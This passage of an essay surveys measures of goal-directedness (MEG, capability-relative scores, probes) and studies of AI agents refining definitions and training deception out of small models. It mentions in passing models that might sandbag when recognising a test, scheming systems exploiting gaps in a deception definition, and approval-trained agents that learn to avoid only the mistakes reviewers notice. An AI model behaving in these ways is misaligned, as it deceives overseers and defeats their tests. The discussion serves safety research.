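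This definition has trouble with systems that fail. Israel Scheffler's 1963 counterexample is a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole that no mouse ever comes out of. We would say that the cat is trying to catch a mouse, but its crouching fits equally well with the hypothesis that it is after a bird. The natural reply is that the cat counts as trying to catch a mouse if it would have caught one that came out.

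Tugby shows that this reply leads to further counterexamples. Suppose that if a mouse appeared, the cat's owner would at that moment offer the cat salmon, and the cat would forget the mouse. The definition then implies that the cat was never after a mouse. One can add the condition that the cat must keep its present desires for long enough. But a bird of prey with poor aim may always wound its prey without killing it. The bird keeps its desires throughout, yet the amended definition implies that it wants to wound its prey. The cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream if one had appeared, but that doesn't show that it was crouching there to get cream.

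Since many of these cases involve some interference, a defender could require only that the cat would have caught the mouse if there had been no obstacles. The defender must then say what counts as an obstacle. A list of all possible obstacles would never end. If an obstacle is whatever would stop the cat from catching the mouse, the condition becomes that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it, which is true of any cat and also of a stone. If an obstacle is whatever hinders the cat in pursuing its goal, the definition is as circular as Meno's last definition of virtue. Tugby doesn't claim to prove that no such definition can work, but he suggests that goal-directedness may be a real property that we can't reduce to facts about what would have happened.

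His problem is most serious for definitions that must give a yes or no answer in every possible case. A measure can instead record how closely a system's behaviour fits a goal over many occasions, so a single case like the salmon need not change the result much.

### Five tests

In 2021 Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman reviewed what philosophers, psychologists and AI safety researchers had written about goal-directedness, and extracted five tests for a definition. (They didn't endorse all the intuitions behind the tests, and some readers would have preferred to start from arguments about AI risk.)

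- Goals: the definition must not count every utility function as a goal.
- Explainability: the definition should provide a way to explain systems by their goals. The more goal-directed a system is, the better this explanation should predict it, compared with a mechanical explanation.
- Generalisation: more goal-directed systems should adapt better to changes in their environment.
- Far-sightedness: more goal-directed systems should consider consequences further in the future.
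- Competence: a system needs only a minimal ability to reach its goal, but more goal-directed systems should pursue it more efficiently.

Four of these desiderata require only that one quantity rise with another, so many different definitions can satisfy them. The far-sightedness test comes almost entirely from AI safety, where the most worrying plans take a long time. A cat that pounces on a mouse looks only seconds ahead, and it seems odd to call it less goal-directed for that reason.

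Shimi and his co-authors first applied the tests to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. On this definition, a system is goal-directed if the stance works better than predicting it from its physics or its design. The definition did well on explainability, which is built into it. It also did well on generalisation, because Dennett expects a system with rich enough connections to the world to adapt to new surroundings, and on competence, because an efficient system is closer to the rational one he assumes. But he doesn't discuss far-sightedness, and he takes his notion of desire from ordinary speech. The reviewers' main complaint was that "works better" is too vague. People see minds in very simple programs. For example, users quickly became attached to ELIZA, an early chatbot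 that did little more than spot keywords and rephrase what they typed.

The reviewers also considered a more precise version, which calls a system goal-directed if the best explanation of its behaviour is that it maximises a utility function. This does better on the test about goals if "best" takes simplicity into account, but they thought how to measure simplicity was an open question. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) had worked out one way in *Agents and Devices*. They describe a device by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent by its beliefs and goals. Their method starts by treating simpler descriptions as more probable, then uses the observed movements to work out whether the system is more likely to be a device or an agent. In small grid worlds, it classified something that ran in circles as a device and something that went straight to a particular zone as an agent. Describing the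 twitching creature as an agent would gain nothing, because its utility function would have to include the same list of twitches as a mechanical rule.

The reviewers also thought a formal definition by Vanessa Kosoy was promising. Roughly, a policy scores at least g if, for some goal, every policy that achieves the goal equally well takes at least g more bits to describe than the goal does. The creature's twitching takes about as many bits to describe as its made-up utility function, so that function gives it a score of about zero. Kosoy proved that when two policies have the same goal, the one with the higher score achieves more of it, as the competence test requires. This definition doesn't mention far-sightedness either.

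### Scoring a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues also started from Dennett in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which introduces a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given utility function, the higher its MEG.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid and sees a piece of cheese to its left or right, each equally likely. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The utility function assigns 1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it. We calculate the score in three steps:

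1. A mouse that wants cheese may be good or bad at getting it, so we consider every possible rate of success. For each rate we take the most random behaviour that achieves it (in the sense of Shannon's entropy), to avoid unnecessary assumptions. In this problem, that means going towards the cheese with the same probability p on either side.
2. We find the p that best predicts the real mouse. The accuracy of a prediction is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did, which is 0.8 ln p + 0.2 ln(1 − p). This is highest at p = 0.8, where it is −0.50.
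3. We subtract the accuracy of a random guess, which is ln ½, or −0.69. The difference is 0.19, and this is the mouse's MEG.

For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the best prediction has p = 1 and an accuracy of ln 1 = 0, so MEG is 0.69. No mouse with two options can score higher. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0. So does a mouse that always turns left, since it gets the cheese only half the time.

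With more options or a series of decisions, the general formula is

MEG = max_β E[Σ (ln π_β(action) − ln(1/number of options))].

The expectation E is over what the system actually does, and the sum runs over its decisions. The model policy π_β becomes more likely to choose better actions as β rises. In a single decision, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). For the mouse, the best β is ln 2, which gives the two directions weights of 2 and ½ and so produces the 80%. If the system's utility function is unknown, one can choose a variable and take the highest score across all utility functions of that variable.

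MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG meets three desiderata:

- Adding a constant to the utility function, or multiplying it by any number except zero, leaves the score unchanged.
- The score is never below 0 or above a bound B, which is the sum of ln(number of options) over all decisions. It is 0 for random behaviour and B for a policy that is the only best one.
- The score is 0 if the system's decisions can't affect the utility.

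The desideratum that multiplying utilities should not change the score excludes some plausible measures. One such measure fixes β at 1 instead of looking for the best value. Its prediction for a perfect mouse has an accuracy of −0.13. Doubling both utilities raises this to −0.018, so the same mouse would seem more goal-directed just because the unit changed.

However, "any number except zero" includes −1, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the maximum score of 0.69 for the goal of getting it. The usual reason for the desideratum is that utility has no natural unit or zero point, but that only justifies multiplying by positive numbers, because multiplying by −1 turns a liking for cheese into a dislike. MacDermott and colleagues defend the result by saying that MEG measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's performance is an accident. They add that one could easily make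 the score negative for policies that do worse than chance.

### MEG and the five tests

MEG passes the test about goals only if someone chooses suitable variables. If we allow utility functions over the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, including the creature's twitching. A language model's actions are the words it produces, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that we would learn little from measuring its goal-directedness towards its own text. MEG can also be misleadingly low if the system's goal concerns something nobody thought to measure.

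MEG partly passes the explainability test. It measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, as the test requires, but it compares those predictions with random guessing instead of a mechanical explanation. A toy mouse that a magnet always pulls towards the cheese would score 0.69, even though the magnet fully explains its behaviour.

MEG fails the generalisation test because it uses only the situations a system normally encounters. The CoinRun agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level would have scored as high for getting the coin as for reaching the end, until somebody moved the coin. In *Discovering Agents*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues had defined an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the perfect size for reducing the flow of water through a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because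 its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition can give different answers for essentially the same causal model, depending on which variables somebody has labelled as mechanisms. Instead, they suggest calculating MEG after deliberately changing the environment, but they leave this to future work.

MEG also fails the far-sightedness test. Suppose a system can affect next week's events only through the state of the world tomorrow. MacDermott and colleagues prove that its MEG for tomorrow's state is then at least as high as its MEG for next week's events. An investigator therefore doesn't have to wait a week for evidence of a long-term goal, but a high score for tomorrow's state doesn't show whether the system has a goal for next week. None of the definitions discussed so far has far-sightedness built in, so none clearly passes all five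 tests. Given how odd the test is for cats, it may be better to ask separately how far ahead a system plans.

MEG does not require a system to be competent at reaching its goal, though the score generally rises with success for policies that do better than chance. The score also depends on how difficult the goal is, so it is not simply a measure of efficiency. MacDermott and colleagues calculated MEG for perfect policies in a small grid with a cliff along one edge. The score was 37.8 with one goal square but 16.8 with three, because more policies do well when the goal is easy, which makes success weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing it. When they searched for the utility function with the best score, the result stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, as it would if those were its only goals.

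### Another measure with the same properties

Shannon's three requirements determined his formula except for the choice of unit, but the three desiderata for MEG also allow measures that differ from MEG by more than a unit. One such rival is MEG²/B, where B is again the upper bound. Changing the unit of utility affects neither MEG nor B, so it doesn't affect the rival. Since MEG lies between 0 and B, the rival does too, and it equals 0 or B exactly when MEG does. It is also 0 if the system can't affect the utility. For the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time, the rival is 0.19²/0.69, or about 0.05, whereas MEG is 0.19.

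Both measures rank policies the same way within a single problem, but they can disagree across problems. Suppose a second mouse faces eight corridors, only one of which leads to cheese, and picks the right one 41% of the time. Its MEG is 0.25 and its bound is ln 8, or 2.08, so its score on the rival measure is 0.25²/2.08, or about 0.03. The second mouse is more goal-directed than the first by MEG but less goal-directed by the rival measure.

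The desiderata can't settle whether MEG or its rival is right. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing the goal and not acting at random, and larger problems allow more evidence. Someone who wants to measure evidence therefore has a good reason to prefer MEG. But making this interpretation a fourth desideratum would exclude the rival only because the interpretation is nearly the definition of MEG. An engineer who compares systems on tasks of different sizes should therefore not rely on the three proofs to decide which system is more goal-directed.

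### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, begin a series of cases against MEG and similar measures with a mouse in a grid that has no cheese. Every strategy is equally good there, so they conclude that, without further qualification, any agent is goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. This doesn't follow from the formula. If the mouse can't affect the utility, only one level of success is possible, and the most random behaviour that achieves it is choosing at random. Using that behaviour to predict the mouse's actions is no better than guessing at random, so MEG is 0 whatever the mouse does. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this, but reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in that grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true only in the sense that they all score 0.

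A slightly different version of the case is more damaging. Suppose the mouse is hungry and searches every corner for cheese that isn't there. Most people would say it is looking for cheese, but its MEG for getting cheese is still 0. This is the same problem as Scheffler's cat, and it shows that MEG is too narrow to match ordinary usage, not too wide. Measuring again with some cheese in the grid would probably fix the problem.

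Rajcic and Søgaard next replace the mouse with a stone, which can't move, and they accept that its MEG is 0. They then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Both actions have equal utility, so MEG is again 0 for every policy. Rajcic and Søgaard say the verdict depends on how we model the situation, for example on whether the two directions lead to different states with the same utility. But MEG depends only on the utilities, so it is 0 in that model too. The score changes only if we allow a utility function that prefers one of the two routes, and then we are asking about a different goal. The black hole example therefore shows that a system's MEG score depends on which goals and variables we ask about, which doesn't refute the definition. MacDermott and colleagues had already said that the choice of variables matters a great deal.

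In another case, two mice smell the same cheese, and each decides where to go while taking account of the other's decision. MEG requires a causal model without loops, and this one has a loop, so MEG gives no score. We could remove the loop by letting each mouse see only the other's previous move, and then treat the second mouse as part of the first one's environment. But the first mouse might run away from the cheese as a bluff, and to predict that we would need to know what it expects the second mouse to think. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation this requires grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The case shows a real limit on where people can use MEG, but MEG does not give a wrong score here.

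Their last objection, about granularity, is that MEG gives goals the same score if they lead to the same behaviour. In the grid, the mouse may behave the same way whether it wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. That is a problem for someone who wants to know the mouse's one true goal. New experiments, such as replacing the cheese with cream cheese, can separate some of the hypotheses, but there will always be others that nobody has separated.

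Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, since any score describes the fit between a system and a chosen model. Their cases show that the score depends on the choice of model. But speed similarly depends on the choice of a frame of reference, and people can measure it well once they agree on one.

### Ability and effort

A system may score badly because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, complain that earlier measures confuse the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and measure it as

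(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with its capabilities − random performance).

A score of 1 means the model fully uses its abilities, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance. Unlike MEG, this score is negative for a system that does worse than chance.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. To find out how well the model can measure, Everitt and colleagues separately ask it to estimate a block's height. They then simulate the towers that a model with those errors would build if it chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose these simulated towers average 17 cm, random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, and the model's real towers average 16.5 cm. Its score is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75.

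Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Besides measuring blocks, the models did three tasks that involved arranging them into two towers of nearly equal height, in some versions with random disturbances and irrelevant Wikipedia passages. Most models fell short of a full score, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and took no more. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

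The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the models and not just the tasks. The score also differed from performance. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was its only task, but no better than the other models when it also had to plan the arrangement, so it got a lower score for goal-directedness.

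Two mice looking for cheese illustrate how this measure differs from MEG. Suppose one mouse always follows its nose, but its nose is right only 80% of the time. Its average utility is 0.6, the best it can do, so it scores 1. The other mouse has a perfect nose but goes the right way only 80% of the time. It also averages 0.6 but could have averaged 1, so it scores 0.6. MEG is 0.19 for both mice if the model includes only where the cheese is. If the model also includes what each mouse smells, MEG is 0.69 for the mouse with the bad nose and still 0.19 for the other. So MEG can also separate ability from effort, but only if the investigator knows what the mouse perceives.

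Everitt and colleagues' measure is the best of these on competence, but it covers only the goal stated in the prompt. It would not reveal a goal the model acquired in training, which is what people worried about scheming want to find. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the measure could help with the stone and the black hole, but it has trouble with both because its formula divides zero by zero when all behaviour leads to the same result.

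The measure's hardest problem is establishing what a model can do. A model that was equally lazy in every task would seem to have little ability, and would get a full score for using all of it. Defining capability as what the model can do when it is fully trying would make the definition circular. Everitt and colleagues avoid the circle by assuming that short tasks demand less goal-directedness than long ones. This is plausible for measuring blocks, and the drop in measurements supports it. The assumption would fail for a model that deliberately did badly whenever it recognised a test of its abilities.

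### Scales, classifiers and probes

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, deal with the triviality problem by giving each policy a score. The score is the probability of getting the policy by choosing a reward function at random and then finding a nearly optimal policy for it, divided by the probability of getting the same policy by choosing policies at random. A policy that is optimal only for a few peculiar reward functions gets a low score. In practice, they train a classifier to guess which of the two methods produced a policy. If both methods are equally common and the classifier gives an 80% probability to the reward-function method, the score is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

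In random worlds with ten states, policies scored higher if they avoided staying in the same state and kept more states within reach. Xu and Rivera extended the idea to the language model LLaMA-2-7B. They trained some versions on feedback about only a few words in each text and others on feedback about every word, and a classifier could tell the two kinds apart by their internal activity. But it isn't clear that less frequent feedback makes a language model more goal-directed. Xu and Rivera admit that it is hard to establish which systems are goal-directed, so the classifier may have learned to recognise something else.

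*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a more recent proposal, the Functional Intentionality Test by Chiappetta and Mahari, which rates a system's purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. The criteria come from American case law and philosophical writing about intent, and regulators could use the resulting levels as thresholds. To rate purpose, assessors check whether the system keeps a stable goal when its instructions are ambiguous or somebody tries to redirect it. This check is useful and close to the generalisation test. But the lowest level of purpose is having "no goal representation", so assessors must already be able to tell whether a system represents a goal.

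Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such representations directly. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids towards a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid didn't significantly change its performance, so it wasn't relying on a particular layout. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it.

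In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. A measure of how well it pursued the goal square would barely reflect this preference, because both paths are optimal. MacDermott and colleagues' warning about unmeasured variables implies that an investigator would have to think of testing for the key to detect the preference.

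Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs for reading information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves broadly fitted this map. Such a map can help separate mistakes from lack of effort, since a move that is wrong on the real grid may be right on the model's map. The same approach might help with a cat at an empty mousehole, if we could find out what the cat expected to come out.

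Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that networks contain goals to detect. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and their classifiers couldn't tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. But the weights determine everything the network does, and running it on both tasks would show which one it had learned. The weights therefore contained the information, and the classifiers failed to extract it. Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a mouse could be looking for cheese while representing only something yellow, so a probe for cheese would find nothing.

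Finding the goal square on a model's internal map doesn't show that the model is trying to get there, either, since the map can include places the model isn't trying to reach. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that store a goal from those that only seem to have one. A researcher could move the goal on the model's internal map, leave the real grid unchanged, and see whether the model heads for the new position.

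## How well do AI agents search for definitions?

Language models can take every role in the method Socrates used on Meno. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested how well models do this over many rounds. The title refers to a version of the method that philosophy graduate students play for fun.

### Fifty rounds of attack and repair

Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a short starting definition for each of 20 everyday concepts, ten of them nouns, such as "friend" and "weed", and ten verbs, such as "to lie" and "to forgive". The starting definition of "friend" was "A person you like who also likes you". One instance of a language model then described a realistic situation that the definition would get wrong, another instance revised the definition to deal with it, and the two steps repeated. The second instance had instructions not to switch to a different concept, make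 the definition trivial or merely list exceptions.

In the larger experiment, each step went at random to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each concept had six chains of 50 rounds, for 6,000 rounds in all. In the other experiment, Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, wrote both the definitions and the counterexamples. Each concept had six chains of ten rounds, for 1,200 rounds in all. In half of the chains the models saw every earlier definition and counterexample, and in the rest they saw only the current definition.

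Opus 4.5 also judged the results. It counted a counterexample as valid if it showed that the definition was too wide or too narrow, and as invalid if the definition already gave the right verdict or the case was confused or irrelevant. It also rated a sample of the definitions from 1 to 5 for accuracy and conciseness.

In the mixed-model chains, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, and its conciseness rating fell from 4.9 to 1.7. Its accuracy rating rose modestly in the first two rounds and then levelled off. The share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% at the start to 9% at the end. In chains that used only Opus 4.5, 36% of counterexamples were valid overall, compared with 21% in the mixed chains, but the share declined in the same way. Opus judged 69% of its own first counterexamples valid, but only 17–30% of those from the sixth round on. Showing Opus the history did not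 help, since 35% of its counterexamples were valid with it and 36% without it.

The share of valid counterexamples probably fell because most of the repairs dealt with problems that did not exist. If the definitions had instead been getting harder to refute, their accuracy ratings should have kept rising. The instructions called for a new counterexample and a new repair in every round, so if 21% of the counterexamples were valid, roughly 40 of the 50 repairs in a mixed chain answered an objection that the judge itself considered mistaken. Williamson warns that a definition fitted to every verdict will probably fit some false ones. These definitions had to fit mostly false ones, and they turned into lists of special cases despite the instructions.

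Each chain also continued from the latest repair, even if an earlier definition was better. A person using the same models could have stopped after two rounds.

The share of counterexamples that were valid varied a good deal by concept. When Opus played alone, it was 55% for definitions of "neighbour" but only 12% for definitions of "mistake", and these differences were fairly stable from one chain to the next. To track how the definitions changed, Drucker and Mahowald had a model break them down into 12 to 16 simple criteria per concept. Giving up resentment stayed in nearly every definition of "to forgive", but the requirement that an expert understand principles, and not just know facts, came and went about four times per chain. A repairer that had learned from earlier rounds would presumably have settled whether to include that requirement.

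### Five human raters

To check the model judge, five people (Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students) rated 60 of Opus's counterexamples without knowing which round each came from. They accepted 32% on average, while Opus accepted 60%.

Everybody accepted a counterexample to the definition "A game is an activity done for fun." A stressed professional poker player isn't having fun, but poker is still a game. Everybody rejected a counterexample about a rural family whose nearest neighbours live two miles away. It was supposed to show that neighbours need not live in "close proximity", but in the country two miles can be close. Opus counted children's make-believe with no fixed rules as a game, citing developmental psychologists and game theorists, but four of the five raters said it wasn't one. The raters also disagreed with each other about a mother who tells her child, "You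 left the milk out again." Three thought this refuted a definition of "to accuse" as saying that someone did something wrong, one thought it was an accusation that the definition covered correctly, and one found the definition ambiguous.

Raw percentages of agreement can mislead here. If two people each reject about four in five counterexamples, they will agree on about two thirds of them by chance. Drucker and Mahowald therefore report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

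κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two raters who agreed most often gave the same verdict on 78% of the items, but their κ was only 0.34. κ ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 across the ten pairs of raters, and was 0.42 between Opus and the majority verdict. By this measure, Opus agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

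The disagreements mostly went one way, which κ doesn't show. The five people made 300 judgements, and 108 differed from Opus's. In 96 of these, the person rejected a counterexample that Opus accepted, and in the other 12 the person accepted one that Opus rejected. Opus accepted 36 of the 60 items, so people agreed with it in 84 of the 180 judgements on items it accepted (47%) and 108 of the 120 on items it rejected (90%). Anyone using such a model to screen counterexamples could therefore discard the ones it rejects fairly safely, but would still have to check the ones it accepts. This also means the shares of valid counterexamples reported above are probably too high, and Drucker and Mahowald treat them as upper bounds.

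The experiment has no human baseline. Philosophers have improved their analyses of causation over decades, but nobody knows whether a group of them would do better than the models in 50 quick rounds. The models defined everyday concepts without being told what the definitions were for. For "neighbour", a town planner and a novelist might want different verdicts on the family in the country. Developers have since released stronger models than any of those tested.

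### Judging objections

A related paper, *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), suggests that stronger models judge philosophical objections better. The researchers collected 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts rated how central, strong, correct and clear each critique was, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 1. The researchers then asked models for the same ratings.

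One text contains a purported derivation of an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts scored this critique 0, 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 scored it 0.9. A better critique is aimed at the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts scored that one between 0.95 and 1.

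Cooper and colleagues compared models by how they ranked pairs of critiques of the same text. A model that ranked a pair in the wrong order got a penalty equal to the difference between the expert's scores for the two critiques. The average penalty was 0.173 for random ratings, 0.158 for GPT-3.5, and 0.080 for GPT-5, the best of the models. Given this improvement over the much older GPT-3.5, today's models probably do better than GPT-5, though how much better can't be estimated from this study.

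Letting a model think at length before answering made little difference. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's penalty from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this kind of thinking mostly on mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to verify, and that the training doesn't carry over to philosophy. If so, a model's success with proofs is weak evidence of how well it judges a definition. The scores also need some caution, because a model could do fairly well by recognising a critique's style. Model-written critiques in the collection are disproportionately weak, and the long ones the researchers wrote are almost always strong.

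### Errors that get past reviewers

Bowkis and colleagues describe a problem that stronger models alone would not solve. It arises on fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed. If developers train an agent on such a task by rewarding whatever people approve of, the training teaches it to avoid only the mistakes that people notice.

Suppose an agent drafts 200 definitions of deception for its supervisors. Half wrongly count honest mistakes like Steffi's as deception, and the other half wrongly leave out silence like Sam's about the garage. The supervisors reject 95% of the first group but only 20% of the second, so they approve 5 definitions from the first and 80 from the second. Training on these approvals would teach the agent to exclude honest mistakes, but would also reward most of the definitions that leave out silence. The supervisors would then find fewer faults, and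 might well conclude that the agent had become good at defining deception.

Human philosophers also want their readers' approval, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect more trouble from AI agents:

- Training optimises an agent's work for approval to a greater extent than a human researcher's work.
- Agents may make mistakes that people wouldn't make, and reviewers aren't used to looking for them.
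- Agents can produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.
- Instances of one model share the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

The last point matters whenever models check each other's definitions. If ten instances of one model fail to find a counterexample, that is weaker evidence that the definition is right than if ten people who think differently fail to find one. When Opus played the Counterexample Game alone, it attacked the definitions, repaired them and judged the results, so a blind spot in its idea of a game could have affected all three steps.

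Bowkis and colleagues also worry about agents that devise their own measures of success, because a flaw in a measure spreads to all the research that relies on it. A definition of deception could easily become such a measure. Experiments eventually refuted the ether, the medium in which light waves supposedly travelled. But if a safety test relies on a faulty definition of deception, the first sign of the fault may be a deceptive system that passes the test and goes into use.

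How serious this is for definitions depends on how often reviewers make the same mistake. Test cases help, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting a hard task is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. But they expect some parts to remain hard, and the five raters' disagreements over single counterexamples support this. Reviewers also cannot judge a case that nobody has thought of.

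### Carlsmith's case for optimism

Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He uses "conceptual research" to mean work that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, because experiments and formal methods don't help much. The category depends on how people can check the work, not on how much insight it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense, because physicists could test it with mathematics and observations.

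Carlsmith's examples of conceptual research include the work on logical induction and attempts to define agency formally, such as the one in *Discovering Agents*. The work on logical induction is both mathematical and conceptual. Anyone with the training can check the proof that logical inductors exist, but no proof can show that being safe from exploitation by traders is what we should want from a reasoner.

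Carlsmith expects that research people can check by experiment will be easier to automate, and that they could then use a great deal of it to find out which methods of checking conceptual work are reliable. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who don't notice them, and see whether AI help makes those people better judges. They could also keep a recent result out of a model's training data and see whether non-experts working with the model can arrive at it. Such experiments are harder to run in philosophy than in physics, but Carlsmith points out that analytic philosophers agree fairly well about what counts as a strong objection, even when they disagree about the big questions.

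Both experiments would work for definitions. The 2001 version of Halpern and Pearl's definition wrongly counts loading the unfired gun as a cause of death. Experimenters could give the definition to people who have never seen this case and test which kind of AI assistance helps them find the fault. The unfired gun case is probably in current models' training data, so the experimenters would need to invent new faults.

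A reply to this optimism is that checking what an agent submits doesn't reveal what it missed. A person can usually judge a counterexample the agent offers, but if the agent reports that it found none, the person can't tell whether the definition is sound or the agent overlooked something.

The same is true of other research, where it often does little harm. An engineer can't verify that an agent proposing faster algorithms hasn't missed an even faster one, but any measurable improvement is still useful. A miss matters more in a definition, which makes a claim about every case. A definition of deception that gets 99 kinds of case right is of little use against a scheming system that uses the one kind it misses.

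Planting faults partly answers the reply, because it lets us estimate how many an agent misses. If an agent finds 15 of 20 planted faults, it probably misses about a quarter of similar faults. But people can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of, and the agent may miss a larger share of other kinds.

### When a benchmark fixes the definition

Agents can do much better when people have already decided what counts as success. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) describes AI agents that looked for ways to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small language models. One was deception. The agents didn't have to define it, because their score came from three parts of MASK, which compares what a model says under pressure with what it says otherwise.

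For each kind of misbehaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. For deception, the target was Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. The agents knew which benchmarks they were trying to improve but never saw the test questions. A separate program did the scoring, and a monitor rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. Methods that clearly damaged the target's general abilities were disqualified.

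The score on each benchmark is the fraction a method closes of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Raising a model from 0.6 to 0.7 on a benchmark where 1 is perfect closes a quarter of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, so a poor result on any one benchmark lowers it sharply. A method that closes 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 of three gaps scores about 0.25, but one that closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0 scores 0.

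For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a held-out benchmark the agents didn't know about. For deception, the benchmark was DeceptionBench, which gives models different incentives to deceive. The top-scoring method for deception used Gemma's answers to neutral questions as the right answers to the same questions under pressure. It also showed Gemma pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true. Gemma had to correct the false statement and continue from the true one, so it couldn't succeed by contradicting everything it was told.

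Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced alignment researchers to propose methods, spending up to eight hours on each idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' winning method used the same basic mechanism.

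The agents' methods became more complicated over time, as the definitions did in the Counterexample Game. But the agents had a score, so they could keep the best method so far and discard a complicated one that did worse.

Their search was also rather narrow, which fits what Bowkis and colleagues say about instances of one model. In one experiment, teams of five agents looked for defences against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests. Some teams started from five different human ideas, and others from a single idea. Chen and colleagues sorted the proposed methods into eight families and measured their variety with Shannon entropy, which would be 3 bits if the agents used all eight equally. The teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits and those with one at 1.5. By the second half of the run, both were near 0.4 bits. Even a large group of agents searching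 for a definition might likewise settle early on one kind.

### Better scores, same deception

A high score on MASK did not always mean less deception elsewhere. Chen and colleagues ranked the methods by their benchmark scores and audited four of them with Petri. In Petri, one model invents new situations and tries to provoke the bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. A judge then rates the worst behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most severe.

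| Method, by rank on the MASK-based score | Deception in the audit |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 |
| 54th percentile | 5.4 |
| 99th percentile (the winner) | 5.7 |

The model was much less deceptive in the audit when trained with a method from the middle of the ranking than with the one at the bottom, but the top method brought no further improvement. The bottom method raised the benchmark score slightly, yet its model was significantly more deceptive in the audit than the untrained one. With only four methods, and margins of about ±0.6 on the last two scores, Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the benefit stops in the middle or grows too slowly to detect.

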